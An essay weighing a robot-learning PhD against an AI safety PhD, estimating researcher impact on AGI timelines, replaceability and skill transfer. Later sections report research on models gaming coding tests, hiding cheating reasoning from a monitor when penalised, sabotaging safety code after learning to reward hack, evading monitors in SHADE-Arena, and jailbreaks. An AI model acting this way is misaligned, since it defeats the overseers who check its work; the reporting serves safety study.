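Nobody has measured s for robot learning. Expert 6 in the 80,000 Hours survey gives a reason to expect it to be small, which is that a project that isn't trying to advance something probably does very little for it compared with the many projects that are. If, for illustration, 5,000 people work on robot learning and together contribute 2% of progress towards AGI, the average researcher among them would bring AGI forward by about a minute and a half for each year of work, or eight minutes over a five-year PhD.

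Computing power also limits how much one more researcher can add. If half of each year's progress would come from larger computers no matter who did the research, adding a researcher speeds up the field half as much as it otherwise would. In a university group whose machines are always busy, a newcomer's experiments displace someone else's, so the gain may be close to zero.

This limit seems looser at the frontier companies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, studied research at Anthropic for 11 weeks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the company's recent acceleration, and it saw no significant bottleneck ahead. If METR is right, better research still adds a good deal there. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic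 in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion.

### One researcher in 6,000

Expert 8 in the survey estimated that one more researcher would speed up machine learning only slightly. Around 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, so adding one raises the total by 1/6,000. With λ = 1, each year of work by a researcher of average ability would then move the field forward by 88 minutes. Expert 8 thought the safety benefits of having a concerned person in the field were likely to be much larger.

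The field has since grown. Silva (2026) counted the main-track papers at ten conferences for *Whose Safety?*, a study of how AI research treats harm to Black people. NeurIPS accepted 2,334 in 2021 and 5,286 in 2025. If the number of authors grew at the same rate, it is now about 13,600, and an average researcher moves the field forward by 39 minutes a year, or 29 minutes with λ = 3/4. Adding the three other large machine-learning conferences in the study would nearly triple the number of papers, though many people publish at more than one of them.

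Conference authors are only a rough stand-in for the people who bring AGI closer. Many of them study narrow problems, and frontier companies keep much of their research secret. *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a Bloomberg column that appeared in Mint, put the combined workforce of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI at more than 11,000, but that includes employees who do no research. A few thousand people could therefore be doing the work that matters most for AGI, in which case each of them contributes more than the NeurIPS figure implies.

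Expert 9 objects to using averages, arguing that AI is a small field with an extreme concentration of talent, in which top researchers and engineers each contribute a large amount of the total progress. Price's law, a rule of thumb about scientific publishing, holds that half of a field's papers come from the square root of the number of its authors. Among 6,000 authors, 77 people would write half the papers. If progress followed the same pattern, each of those 77 would move the field forward by about 2.4 days a year, and each of the others by about 44 minutes.

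Expert 8's average is therefore about double the right figure for nearly everyone and far too low for a few. For a new student who is as likely as anyone else to end up among the 77, the average is still 88 minutes, but half of that comes from the roughly 1-in-77 chance of becoming one of them.

The evidence for such concentration is suggestive. *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* finds that a group of about √N front-runners may write most of the papers before the next major innovation, in line with Price's law. The 2012 study of academic careers found that star scientists were much more efficient than others at turning collaborators into output. Mint reports that a core team of about a dozen people at DeepMind, a company of roughly 4,000, did most of its work on protein folding, which won a Nobel Prize. But papers are a crude measure of progress, and people remember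 the protein team because it succeeded. The team also had DeepMind's money and computers.

Rare insights may matter more than steady output. Expert 11 considers someone whose brilliant insight would bring AGI forward by six months. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of such an insight would bring AGI forward by more than four hours on average, which is more than an average NeurIPS author would contribute over a five-year PhD. Expert 11 notes that such a person can choose not to reveal the insight to their employer. Anthropic gave a similar reason for its redactions. Its cofounder Sam McCandlish said, in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that explaining what drives the speed-up was commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster.

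Small individual effects also add up when many people follow the same advice. If an adviser persuades 500 average researchers to enter a field of 13,600, the field advances by about ten extra days for every year they work. Expert 8 accepts that the one-in-6,000 argument doesn't cover big actors such as companies and funders. It doesn't excuse an organisation that advises thousands of students either.

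### Counting safety researchers

80,000 Hours estimated that about 300 people were working on technical ways to reduce existential risk from AI in 2022, with a 90% range of 76 to 536 full-time equivalents. With λ = 3/4, one more average researcher would have moved a field of 300 forward by 22 hours a year. The gain would have been 12 hours a year in a field of 536 and three and a half days in a field of 76.

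*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists 67 active technical organisations with 604 full-time equivalents, and about 500 more people in policy, governance and advocacy. Each organisation's number is an intuitive guess based on its staff page, LinkedIn and publications. Commenters thought several entries were too low, including 40 people for Anthropic and 30 for Google DeepMind. One noticed that the new edition had raised the estimates for past years because it included newly discovered groups that had existed for some time. The commenter suggested that if this pattern continues, the true technical total may be 50–100% higher than the current estimate, or about 900 to 1,200.

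The number of safety staff depends heavily on who is counted. In a separate count for the column in Mint, the business intelligence firm Glass.ai searched online profiles and found 373 full-time safety staff at the four companies, 119 of them at Anthropic. The count included people who work on security or on protecting users' mental health, as well as fellows on temporary contracts. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic still called the estimates too low but declined to give their own.

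Counting authors gives a far larger estimate of the field's size. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) found 20,690 authors on 6,442 papers about AI safety or ethics, and classed 45% of the papers as purely about safety. If the authors divide in the same proportion, about 9,200 people have written on safety. Silva used a language model to classify abstracts and found that safety rose from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 (about 35) to 6.4% in 2025 (about 1,290).

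These counts are easier to reconcile than they look, because the formula takes full-time equivalents and most authors of a safety paper also work on other things. If 9,200 people spent a tenth of their time on safety, that would equal 920 full-time researchers, which is within the commenter's corrected range. The table uses λ = 3/4 and average ability throughout.

| Group | Researchers | Progress from one more year of work |
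|---|---|---|
| Technical safety, 2022 | 300 | 22 hours |
| Technical safety, 2025 | 604 | 11 hours |
| Technical safety, 2025, doubled for a possible undercount | 1,208 | 5 hours |
| Everyone who has written a safety paper, as if full time | about 9,200 | 43 minutes |
| NeurIPS authors, 2025, scaled up from 2021 | about 13,600 | 29 minutes |

### When the smaller field wins

Based on the count of 604, a year of work advances safety research about 22 times as much as it advances general machine learning. This assumes that the student is equally good at both and that crowding is equally bad in both. The two effects would be equal only if the student were about 22 times as good, relative to colleagues, at general machine learning as at safety research.

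If a student does five years of average capabilities research instead of average safety research, AGI arrives about two and a half hours sooner, and safety research ends up about 54 hours behind where it would have been. If bringing AGI forward by an hour does as much harm as losing an hour of safety progress, nearly all the harm comes from the safety work left undone. Expert 9 wrote that a talented person who chooses safety over capabilities has double the impact, because they slow one field and speed up the other. With these headcounts, slowing capabilities adds about 4% to the impact of the safety work. It would double the impact only if bringing AGI forward by an hour did about 22 times as much harm as an hour of safety progress does good.

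The comparison therefore requires a ratio, h, of the harm from AGI arriving a month sooner to the benefit of safety research being a month further along. Expert 1, who favours learning at AI companies early in a career, says their advice would probably change if they were confident that the harm was much greater than the benefit.

With an exchange rate, the student can work out how long it would take to make up for training in capabilities. After five years of such research, the time needed in safety is

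5 × h × (safety headcount / capabilities headcount) × (q in capabilities / q in safety)

With h = 1, equal ability and headcounts of 604 and 13,600, the answer is less than three months. Doubling the safety headcount raises it to about five months, and setting h to 10 instead raises it to a little over two years. Someone who is average at safety but 40 times as productive as the average capabilities researcher, roughly like one of the 77, would need almost nine years. The robot-learning student described earlier, who brings AGI forward by eight minutes over a whole PhD, would need less than a week.

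This covers only the harm done. To come out ahead of a classmate who went straight into safety, the student must also make up for five missing years of safety work. If both have 30 years left before retirement or AGI, the one who trained first has 25 years for safety work while the classmate has 30, so the training must make them at least 20% more productive to make up the difference.

h depends partly on a person's values. Someone who gives great weight to the diseases that advanced AI might cure will mind its early arrival less than someone who thinks mainly of future generations. A student also has to decide whether it is acceptable to do a small harm now if they expect to outweigh it later. Expert 5, who rejects publishing capabilities advances on grounds of both consequences and duty, would still object even if the harm would soon be outweighed. The commenter's complaint about robotics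 applies to safety too, since a month of safety research is worth having only if it makes a catastrophe less likely.

### Whether faster progress is harmful

If only the amount of safety work finished before AGI mattered, h would be about 1, because delaying AGI by a month would have the same effect as putting safety work a month ahead. The experts disagree about what else a delay would change.

Expert 3 thinks some safety problems need serial time, meaning that each step has to wait for the one before. In the expert's example, humanity would survive for five years after inventing AGI, and a problem takes 20 years to solve without AGI to study or ten years with it. Researchers could do half the work in the five years with AGI, so they would need to spend ten years doing the other half before it arrives. If AGI arrives after eight years, they will have done 40% of the work and will need six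 more years, one more than they have.

These numbers only illustrate the argument, and Expert 3 concedes that few people can tell where the serial bottlenecks are. Problems differ in how well they can be divided among workers. In a reply to a comment on the field-growth analysis, its author contrasted the Apollo programme, which took about 400,000 workers, with the discovery of the law of gravitation, which took one person. If AI safety is more like discovering the law of gravitation, extra safety researchers achieve little and h is well above 1, because a month's delay achieves something that more staff can't. That would weaken the case for joining safety research as one of many, but not the case for starting early on a slow problem that everyone else has neglected. Expert 4 adds that faster progress leaves less time for governance and for concerned people to reach senior positions.

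Expert 4 also says that one reason to want AGI sooner is that fewer developers would be building it at the critical time. A company without close rivals loses little by holding back a system for testing, and a few companies can agree on limits more easily than many. The Indian Express reports that when Anthropic's chief executive called for a voluntary slowdown in 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while the head of Nvidia and President Trump did not. An agreement among those companies would become harder to keep if ten more caught up with them. But this benefit depends on speeding up the leaders. A student who publishes a useful method helps the followers at least as much, and may add competitors.

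Expert 6 argues that heavy spending now leaves less room for a sudden increase near AGI. Companies that use a tenth of the computing power they could obtain can scale up tenfold once AGI looks close, while companies that already use half can only double. Reaching AGI while there are fewer chips in the world would also leave less room for such a jump. Faster research would have this effect only if the stock of chips grows at much the same pace whatever happens in AI research. To the extent that companies buy chips because models have improved, faster research also makes the chips arrive sooner.

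Expert 3 believes the harm of hastening AGI completely outweighs such benefits. Expert 4 thinks the considerations on each side are of similar size and nobody should be confident of the answer. Expert 8 doubts that shortening timelines today reduces safety much, compared with the benefit of being well placed when the critical period comes. None of them estimates h. The arguments in favour of speed concern leading companies and very large budgets, so they are weak for a student who will publish openly, and it seems safer to assume that h is at least 1. How far h exceeds 1 makes little difference to a student considering a thesis on four-legged walking, but it could decide the matter for one considering a thesis on cheaper training of large models, especially if the student turns out to be very good at it.

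### AI systems as researchers

So far N has been the number of human researchers, but AI systems now do part of the research. How this changes the newcomer's share depends on how people use them. If every researcher has an AI assistant that doubles their output, the newcomer still contributes 1/N of the total. If AI systems work on their own and do as much as all the human researchers together, the effective N doubles and the newcomer's share halves. Anthropic still seems closer to the first case. According to The Indian Express, METR found that people remain in control and that most of the acceleration comes from using models as assistants, though there are signs that autonomous work will soon play a larger role.

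The models behind Anthropic's acceleration are unreleased, so a university student has to work with weaker assistants. If company researchers double their output and the student's stays the same, the student's q relative to theirs falls by half, in both safety and capabilities.

Early work also loses value as N grows. A researcher-year finished today leaves one less to do at the end, and the N people working then would have done it in 1/N of a year. The field-growth analysis puts growth in technical safety staff at 21% a year, which would turn 604 people into about 1,570 in five years. Ignoring crowding, a year of safety work done now would then save the field less than six hours, instead of the 14 it would save a field of 604. If AI systems had by then added the equivalent of 10,000 researchers, it would save about 45 minutes. Early work keeps more of its value when later researchers can't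 do it faster, as with Expert 3's serial problems, or when people need the results before they can trust AI systems to do safety research.

The same dilution applies to capabilities research, where it may be stronger. One commenter on the analysis estimated that the number of capabilities researchers was growing 30–40% a year. If companies also assign most of their AI systems to capabilities, a student's ability to speed up AGI will shrink faster than their ability to advance safety.

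## Who would have taken the place instead

Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would have done the same work if you had not taken the place. When 80,000 Hours started, it introduced the idea with the example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If another surgeon would have taken the same post and performed most of the same operations, the first surgeon's choice of career saved far fewer than 100 lives. A student who takes a place that others wanted has to correct for this when using estimates of how much one more researcher speeds up a field.

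80,000 Hours has given replaceability less weight since 2015, when Todd explained in its article *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* how people were misusing the idea. Some reasoned that they could take a harmful job because someone else would do the harm anyway. Others concluded that they would achieve little at an excellent charity because someone else would do the good. Todd replied that replaceability shows only that a person's effect is smaller than it looks, and nobody knows by how much. Even if the effect is half as large as it looks, a person in a very harmful job still does great harm.

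Todd gave three reasons to expect the correction to be modest or unpredictable. An employer may find nobody else suitable at the same salary and leave the post empty. The person who gets the offer is often much better than the runner-up. And the runner-up goes on to do something else, which may also be valuable. Todd apologised for the organisation's early presentations, which had sometimes suggested that a person's direct effect is close to zero and used this to partly defend harmful jobs. He feared they had also put people off working for good organisations, including 80,000 Hours itself.

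### Christiano's analysis

*Replaceability* (Christiano, 2013) works through a series of answers, each meant to be less naive than the one before. The simplest is to count everything the job achieves. A more careful answer is to assume that a substitute would otherwise do the job, and to count only the salary the worker can give away and whatever they would do differently from the substitute. But one more willing worker lowers wages slightly, which leads employers to hire slightly more people. Christiano expected that in most industries other workers would move elsewhere so readily that the total amount of work would hardly change.

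The displaced worker then takes another job, displaces someone there, and so on. Nobody can trace the whole chain, so Christiano considered where the economy would settle. He concluded that whichever job a newcomer takes, the result is more of whatever work the market rewards most at the margin for people with the same skills. On this view, a machine-learning graduate would have much the same effect whether they entered robotics or safety, because other graduates would choose different jobs in response.

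Christiano's last step qualifies this conclusion, because workers also differ in what they value. A graduate who chooses safety over a better-paid job slightly changes what the workforce is willing to do, and therefore which work gets done. The effect is larger if the graduate's values are so unusual that nobody else would consider the job. Christiano said he didn't know whether the later steps were sound. They rely on a large market in which people move freely. That describes software engineering better than it describes doctoral admissions in a field of several hundred researchers.

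### Counting the next candidate

For a single place, the student can do the calculation directly. Let y be what the student would achieve there and n what the next candidate would achieve there. Let a be what that candidate adds elsewhere if the student displaces them. Finally, let j be the number of extra filled places, between 0 and 1, that result from one more person being willing to do the work. The student's effect is

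(y − n) + (1 − j) × a + j × n

The term y − n is the difference between the two people's work. The candidate goes elsewhere only if the student displaces them, so a is multiplied by 1 − j. If an extra place appears, both the student and the candidate do their work, which adds j × n.

William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found 80,000 Hours, gives a numerical example in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013). A charity doctor saves ten lives a week and her replacement would have saved nine, so she makes a difference of one life a week. If the replacement instead saves six lives a week at another charity, the first doctor's difference rises to seven. If there is also an even chance that the first charity would employ both of them, it rises to 8.5. Her difference depends far more on what happens to the other doctor than on which of the two is better.

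### Whether one more applicant means one more job

Economists can estimate j with a standard model of supply and demand, which 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* applies to careers. Suppose that for every dollar by which pay falls, employers in an industry offer d more jobs and s workers leave. When one more person becomes willing to work there, pay falls by x dollars, until the extra jobs match the extra workers:

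d × x = 1 − s × x

So x = 1/(d + s), and the industry gains d/(d + s) jobs. The same fraction holds for percentage responses, because employers and workers start from the same pay and the same number of jobs:

j = e_d / (e_d + e_s)

When pay falls by 1%, hiring rises by e_d percent and the supply of workers shrinks by e_s percent. If e_d and e_s are equal, j is 0.5, which means a 50% chance that one more job exists.

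A university department with money for ten robotics PhDs will fill ten places whether 60 or 61 people apply. Its hiring doesn't respond to pay, so e_d and j are both 0. 80,000 Hours makes the same point about British medical training, where the number of places is nearly fixed. The market for qualified doctors is more open, and by one estimate each doctor who joins it adds 0.6 of a job.

A student who plans to train in robotics and then leave doesn't add to the number of people with robotics doctorates by taking a capped place. If the next applicant would have stayed in robotics for life, the student's departure leaves the field with one fewer trained worker. Employers will partly make up for this by attracting someone else, but on this count the plan may slow robotics a little.

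Some PhD places are not capped in this way. A professor with a grant may leave a place empty for a year rather than give it to a weak applicant. In that case no one else would have taken the place, so everything the student does there is additional. The student can ask the professor what will happen to the place if they turn it down.

Companies that hire quickly are at the other end of the scale. Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown* describes companies, such as the trading firm Jane Street, that hire everyone who meets a certain standard. Someone who joins takes nobody's place, so j is 1. Christiano questioned this in a comment on the essay, because firms can raise the standard as good applicants become more plentiful across the industry, which offsets part of each newcomer's contribution. Todd suggested in another comment that j usually lies between 0.2 and 0.8. 80,000 Hours expects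 that hiring everyone who meets a standard is rare for junior posts.

Suppose e_d is 3 for an AI company, because it would hire many more people if salaries were slightly lower, and e_s is 1. Then j is 0.75. If engineers respond to pay as strongly as the company does, e_s is also 3 and j falls to 0.5. These values are invented, since there seem to be no estimates for AI companies or robotics PhDs. Estimates vary widely even for well-studied occupations. One study estimated that the supply of nurses to a single hospital has an elasticity of 1.3 to 3.8, and a later one put it at 0.1. If e_d were 1, those estimates would put j anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9.

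### The robotics place and the safety place

Suppose both PhD programs have a fixed number of places. In the earlier example, the student would write four useful papers in robotics and the next applicant would write three. If the student takes the place and the other applicant leaves research, robotics gains one paper. If that applicant joins another laboratory and adds one paper there, robotics gains two. In either case, at least half of the student's contribution to robotics would have happened anyway.

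Suppose the student would also write four useful papers in the safety group. How much those papers add depends on who would otherwise have taken the place, and in particular on how much that person cares about AI risk.

| Next candidate for the safety place | Useful papers in this place | Useful papers added elsewhere in safety | Papers the student adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned about risk, finds another safety place | 3 | 2 | 3 |
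| Concerned about risk, finds no other safety place | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Unconcerned, drifts to topics that matter less | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Concerned about risk, suits the topic better than the student | 5 | 0 | −1 |

The unconcerned candidate writes fewer useful papers because people who care about a project work harder in ways that nobody can monitor, and are more creative and flexible than people who do it only for pay. Christiano (2013) describes this effect in some rough notes on careers and thought it was quite large in practice, though he had no measurements. It could be especially large in a safety PhD, where a student chooses many of the questions.

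Displaced candidates can also switch fields. If the runner-up for the safety place would join a capabilities team at a frontier company instead, some of that team's progress counts against taking the place. Taking the robotics place has a benefit that is easy to overlook if the runner-up would then go into safety. Safety research is small enough that the student may know the other candidates and can ask about their plans.

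Safety work still has a much larger direct effect after a large correction for work that others would have done anyway. On the earlier figures, five years of average safety research moves its field forward by about 54 hours. If three quarters of that progress would have happened anyway, the student adds about 14 hours. This is about 100 times the eight minutes by which a robot-learning PhD might hasten AGI, even if nobody else would have done any of the robotics work. Safety work also stays ahead of five years of average research in general machine learning if at least about 5% of the safety progress would not have happened otherwise. Both comparisons use the same one-for-one exchange rate between safety progress and AGI's arrival as before, and leave out what the student learns.

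### When colleagues share your values

Safety organisations often choose between applicants who all want to reduce the same risk. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* argues that a strong applicant can still make a large difference by joining one. A programmer who joins one charity frees the runner-up to join a second, which would otherwise have hired someone weaker. That person, who is still competent, can then go to a third charity that had nobody fully qualified. According to the essay, there are also posts that nobody else would take, and machine-learning experts are likely to find some of them in government and at small charities.

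The gains along such a chain add up neatly if the jobs are equally important. Suppose four people would write 4, 3, 2 and 1 papers, and the ablest joins a field with places for three. Everyone else moves down one place and the last person drops out. The three places gain one paper each:

(4 − 3) + (3 − 2) + (2 − 1) = 4 − 1 = 3

The people in the middle cancel out, so the newcomer only needs to compare themselves with the last person to get in. For a large project, Christiano recommends a similar comparison, with roughly the weakest person working on it. The student could ask a safety organisation about the hire it was least sure about, which is an easier question to answer than how replaceable the student is.

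In the discussion of the essay, one reader pointed out that good support staff also save their colleagues' time. The reply was that this counts only if the next candidate would have saved less.

A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum tested these comparisons with a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws many random cases and counts the results. Each of two fields had people with different levels of talent and jobs that made different use of it. The most talented people got the best jobs, and each person's output was their talent multiplied by the job's value. The program then picked one successful candidate at random from each field to represent the same person's prospects in both. The writer used three rules of thumb to choose a field for that person, and found the right answer by calculating everyone's total output with and without that person. The simulation ran 10,000 times for each of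 four scenarios.

| Scenario | Count all your work | Compare with next candidate | Compare with weakest person hired | Full count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical fields | 49.9% | 50.7% | 50.0% | 50.1% |
| Field A has more talented people | 69.6% | 62.3% | 61.8% | 62.4% |
| Field B has a tenth of the people and jobs | 50.7% | 26.0% | 53.4% | 49.4% |
| Ten people per job in A, two in B | 67.9% | 55.8% | 56.2% | 56.5% |

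The percentages show how often each method chose field A. Someone who compared themselves only with the next candidate chose the small field 74% of the time, although the full count favoured it only about half the time. When there are few candidates, neighbouring ones tend to be further apart in ability, so the newcomer appears harder to replace. But the gap matters less once the displaced candidates move down the chain. Safety is much smaller than machine learning, so a student who looks only at the next candidate could overrate the safety place.

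The simulation supports comparing yourself with the weakest person hired less strongly than the table suggests. Two methods can each choose field A half the time and still disagree in every case, as is clear when the fields are identical. The simulation assumed that employers always pick the best candidates and that displaced people find new jobs at once. It measured only useful output, so it can't represent a displaced safety researcher who starts advancing capabilities. The writer warned that the code might contain errors, and saw only a 15% chance that people would do noticeably more good by adopting the method.

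### "Someone else would do it anyway"

People make the replaceability argument most often about frontier companies, because so many people apply to them. 80,000 Hours doesn't find it strong. Hiring rounds are imperfect, but an offer is some evidence that a person would do the work better than the next candidate, and if the work is harmful, doing it better does more harm. The companies' high salaries and fast hiring also suggest that they are short of talent, so one more capable applicant probably means more work gets done. 80,000 Hours adds that replaceability is usually too hard to model to be an important factor.

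That last point is the weakest. In his comment on Kuhn, Christiano argued that uncertainty about hiring is no reason to assume that each recruit adds a whole job. He would default to supply and demand, which usually gives a fraction of a job. The other two points still hold. With j at 0.5 and a runner-up who is 80% as productive, a new recruit adds at least 60% of their apparent output, before counting anything the runner-up does for a rival company, so someone who thinks the work is harmful can't dismiss most of the harm as inevitable.

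### Whether being replaceable excuses harm

The moral objection applies even if the correction is close to 100%. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a hitman who is about to shoot someone. It would still be wrong for you to shoot the victim first. Most moral theories that consider more than consequences treat harming someone as wrong even if the same harm would happen without you.

80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* gives several further reasons against taking one, some of which should persuade people who care only about consequences. A harmful job can damage a person's reputation and character, and taking one makes such jobs more acceptable to others, regardless of who would otherwise have filled the post. People also tend to overestimate the good they will do later, particularly if they gain money or status in the meantime. Under a quarter of 931 philosophers in one survey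 accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, so 80,000 Hours thinks it unwise to stake a career on that theory being right.

MacAskill offers the best answer to the objection. He imagines a woman who becomes a petrochemical engineer to give away much of her salary. If she refused the job, someone else would take it and emit at least as much carbon dioxide. Emissions harm everyone slightly, so if the total is no higher, her choice leaves nobody worse off. It also benefits the people who receive her donations. Everyone threatened by climate change would, if well informed, ask her to take the job, whereas shooting first in the hitman case helps nobody.

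He compares her to Jim, a character in a story by the philosopher Bernard Williams. Jim can save 19 people by killing one who would die anyway. Even Williams, a critic of utilitarianism, thought Jim should probably do it. MacAskill also cites Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately kept them inefficient, and used the money he made to save 1,200 Jews. 80,000 Hours accepts Schindler as an exception, but stresses that he was in an emergency.

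MacAskill's answer works best when the newcomer does no more harm than the replacement would, and harms the same people. Speeding up AGI affects everyone, whoever does the research, just as carbon emissions do. But a more able capabilities researcher usually speeds up progress more, while a more able engineer doesn't necessarily emit more carbon. The robotics group presumably chose the student for being better than the next applicant. The student can still avoid doing more harm than that applicant by picking a thesis topic with less bearing on general AI than the applicant would have picked. Doctoral students can often do this, but employees whose managers set their projects usually can't.

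If the newcomer does more harm than the replacement would have, MacAskill requires that the harm be an unintended side effect and that the benefit be much larger. 80,000 Hours suggests that many people would permit a serious harm if the benefits were roughly 100 times as large, though views range from 10 to 1,000 times, and that two to five times may be enough for a side effect. These figures assume that the benefits are certain, so a real plan should exceed them by a comfortable margin.

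In the earlier comparison with a classmate who goes straight into safety, the student had to become 20% more productive to break even. If training elsewhere makes the student 25% more productive, the gain is 1.25 years of safety work. On the earlier figures, that is about 100 times the harm from a robot-learning PhD, but less than six times the harm from five years of average general machine-learning research. Robot learning therefore roughly meets the stricter standard, while general machine learning barely meets the looser one. If the student never moves to safety, neither field meets any standard.

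In another of Williams's examples, which doesn't depend on ratios, George can take a job at a chemical weapons factory, where he would do less harm than the zealous person who would replace him. Williams thought George had a strong reason to refuse because the work goes against his deepest convictions. MacAskill replies that people can be mistaken about what their convictions require. Friedrich Engels hated his job at a capitalist firm but kept it to fund Karl Marx's work, and MacAskill thinks he showed more integrity by staying. A student who avoids capabilities research only because it leaves less time for safety work can accept this reply, but one who thinks it is wrong in itself to help build dangerous systems is in George's position.

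People can also misuse the ratios. 80,000 Hours is wary of the claim that the training makes up for a junior researcher's small contribution to capabilities, because similar reasoning can justify unethical acts. It doesn't rule the claim out, but advises people to try hard to get their training somewhere less harmful. The student already has such an offer, the safety PhD, so the robotics place would have to provide clearly better training to justify even a small harm.

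## What skills carry over from robotics and learning research to safety

Better training in the robotics group helps a future safety researcher only as far as the skills carry over. Alex Irpan's move from robotics to safety is the best-documented case. He spent eight years in Google's robotics research, joined Google DeepMind's AI safety team in the summer of 2024, and explained the decision on his blog.

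### Irpan's move

Some of Irpan's reasons for leaving robotics had nothing to do with AI risk. He had been on the robotics team longer than any of his last three managers, and he wanted to find out whether he could learn another field. He had also always cared more about agents than about robots. He liked reinforcement learning (RL) because it can in principle exceed human ability, but the lack of superhuman ability wasn't what held robots back. Imitation learning, which is easier to debug and shows results sooner, had displaced most RL in robotics, while language model researchers were adopting RL. Irpan expected software agents to work before general-purpose robots did. If he stayed, he expected to spend more time on the boundary between software and hardware and less on how an agent reasons.

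Irpan's worry about safety came from ordinary machine-learning experience. Researchers can easily give a system an objective that differs from what they want, or miss a situation in which it behaves badly. They cope by watching the system closely, but Irpan doubted this would work for superhuman systems or for systems whose output nobody has time to review. He put the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 2% and thought that was high enough to justify working on the problem. Safety research had been too theoretical to attract him in the early 2010s, but by 2024 plenty of experimental work suited his skills.

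A colleague of Irpan's argued for staying in robotics because research rewards specialists, and robotics is specialised enough to give its researchers an edge over those in general machine learning. Irpan thought this made sense but rejected it because he expected other fields to run into problems that roboticists already knew, so some of his experience would still be useful. He planned to pick projects that used it while he caught up on what he didn't know.

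Irpan (2024) argued that robotics is slow because its researchers can't avoid the hard problems, and that few of those problems are peculiar to robots. Any program that acts on the world sees only part of it, and the world keeps changing. He gave examples from software. Researchers found a way to beat Go programs that are normally superhuman, and one of them, a strong amateur at best, used it to win more than 90% of his games against a top program. A chatbot that searches the web can find news stories about its own past mistakes and change its answers. When users insisted that ChatGPT had got worse, their theories reminded Irpan of those he and his colleagues used to invent when a robot's success rate suddenly dropped. He expected roboticists to be ahead of others at evaluation, because they had been complaining about it for years.

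A little over a year after the move, Irpan, Turner and colleagues published *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025). Language models tend to agree with whatever belief a user states (sycophancy), and they sometimes grant a harmful request if the user wraps it in special text (a jailbreak). Consistency training teaches a model to respond to the altered prompt as it would to the plain one. The researchers tried training the model's outputs to match and training its internal activations to match. On Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, both methods reduced sycophancy about equally, but matching outputs worked better against jailbreaks. In a summary for other safety researchers, they explain that consistency training avoids the problems of training on a fixed set of model answers, which may follow outdated guidelines or come from a weaker model.

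Roboticists do something similar when they vary the friction in a simulator. The resemblance fits Irpan's prediction, but it can't show how much of the project came from robotics. Five people wrote the paper, and the other first author, Alex Turner, had worked on safety since 2018. The paper does show that an experienced robot-learning researcher can complete a safety project with an established colleague in about 15 months.

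The method has since had mixed results. *Consistency Training Is Not Neutral to Alignment* (2026) tested seven consistency methods on 108 models that researchers had fine-tuned to misbehave. The training generally suppressed reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task) but made sycophancy worse. One likely reason is that a model that already flatters users gives poor answers to learn from.

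Irpan had warned that the move might not be permanent. He wrote six posts over the following year, and none of them followed up on the one about changing fields (Irpan, 2025).

### Running experiments and finding bad rewards

A student who trains robots with reinforcement learning (RL) learns that a run can fail without an error message, for example because the reward has the wrong sign. An apparent improvement may also come from a lucky random seed, so the student gets used to repeating runs before believing it. Safety teams need people with this experience because companies now train their most capable models with large-scale RL, and researchers often deliberately train models to misbehave to test remedies.

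Debugging a badly specified reward carries over even more directly. In OpenAI and DeepMind's 2017 work on learning from human preferences, a simulated robot that had to grasp an object learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to grasp it. The predicted reward would have risen as usual, so someone had to watch the clips, work out what the human judges had rewarded, and add lines to the scene so the judges could see depth.

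OpenAI described a similar investigation in March 2025. A reasoning model being trained by RL on programming tasks learned to pass tests without solving the problems, for instance by ending the program before the tests ran. A second model caught much of this by reading the first one's written reasoning, which often stated the plan. But when the researchers also penalised the model for reasoning about cheating, it learned to leave that reasoning out and kept cheating. Adding a penalty for whatever went wrong is a normal fix in robotics, but here it made the cheating harder to detect.

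In November 2025, Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat on coding exercises also began to misbehave in unrelated ways, such as sabotaging code for safety research. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those exercises largely prevented the other misbehavior. Experience in robot learning wouldn't suggest this fix, because a walking robot that exploits a flaw in its simulator doesn't become untrustworthy in other tasks. A robotics graduate would know how to diagnose a bad reward but would have to learn much of how to correct its effects.

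### Evaluating systems that act

*From Machine Learning to Robotics* (2021) lists problems that roboticists have to deal with but mainstream machine learning typically ignored, including conditions very unlike those in training and actions with lasting, possibly dangerous effects. In 2021 language models could do little except write text. Now that they operate computers, developers have to worry about them deleting files or sending e-mails by mistake, much as Irpan expected.

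Robot trials are slow, so roboticists have to draw conclusions from few of them. Suppose one controller puts the cup on the shelf in 16 of 20 runs and another in 12 of 20. The gap is 20 percentage points, but its standard error is

√(0.8 × 0.2/20 + 0.6 × 0.4/20) ≈ 0.14

or 14 points, so luck could easily explain it. With 100 runs each at the same rates, the standard error falls to about 6 points and the gap is convincing.

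Safety evaluations need the same arithmetic for rare events. If an agent behaves well in all of n independent runs, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 300 runs without a failure, the rate could be 1%, or 10,000 failures in a million uses.

SHADE-Arena, a 2025 safety test that Anthropic helped to develop, gives AI agents a normal office task to do with software tools and a harmful second task to attempt secretly, while another model monitors them. The best agent at the time completed both tasks undetected in 27% of runs. Building a test like this takes skills that a roboticist has, such as designing a realistic environment and deciding what counts as success. A roboticist is less prepared for a capable language model that may recognise the test and behave better because of it, since robot arms don't do this.

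### Engineering and the choice of questions

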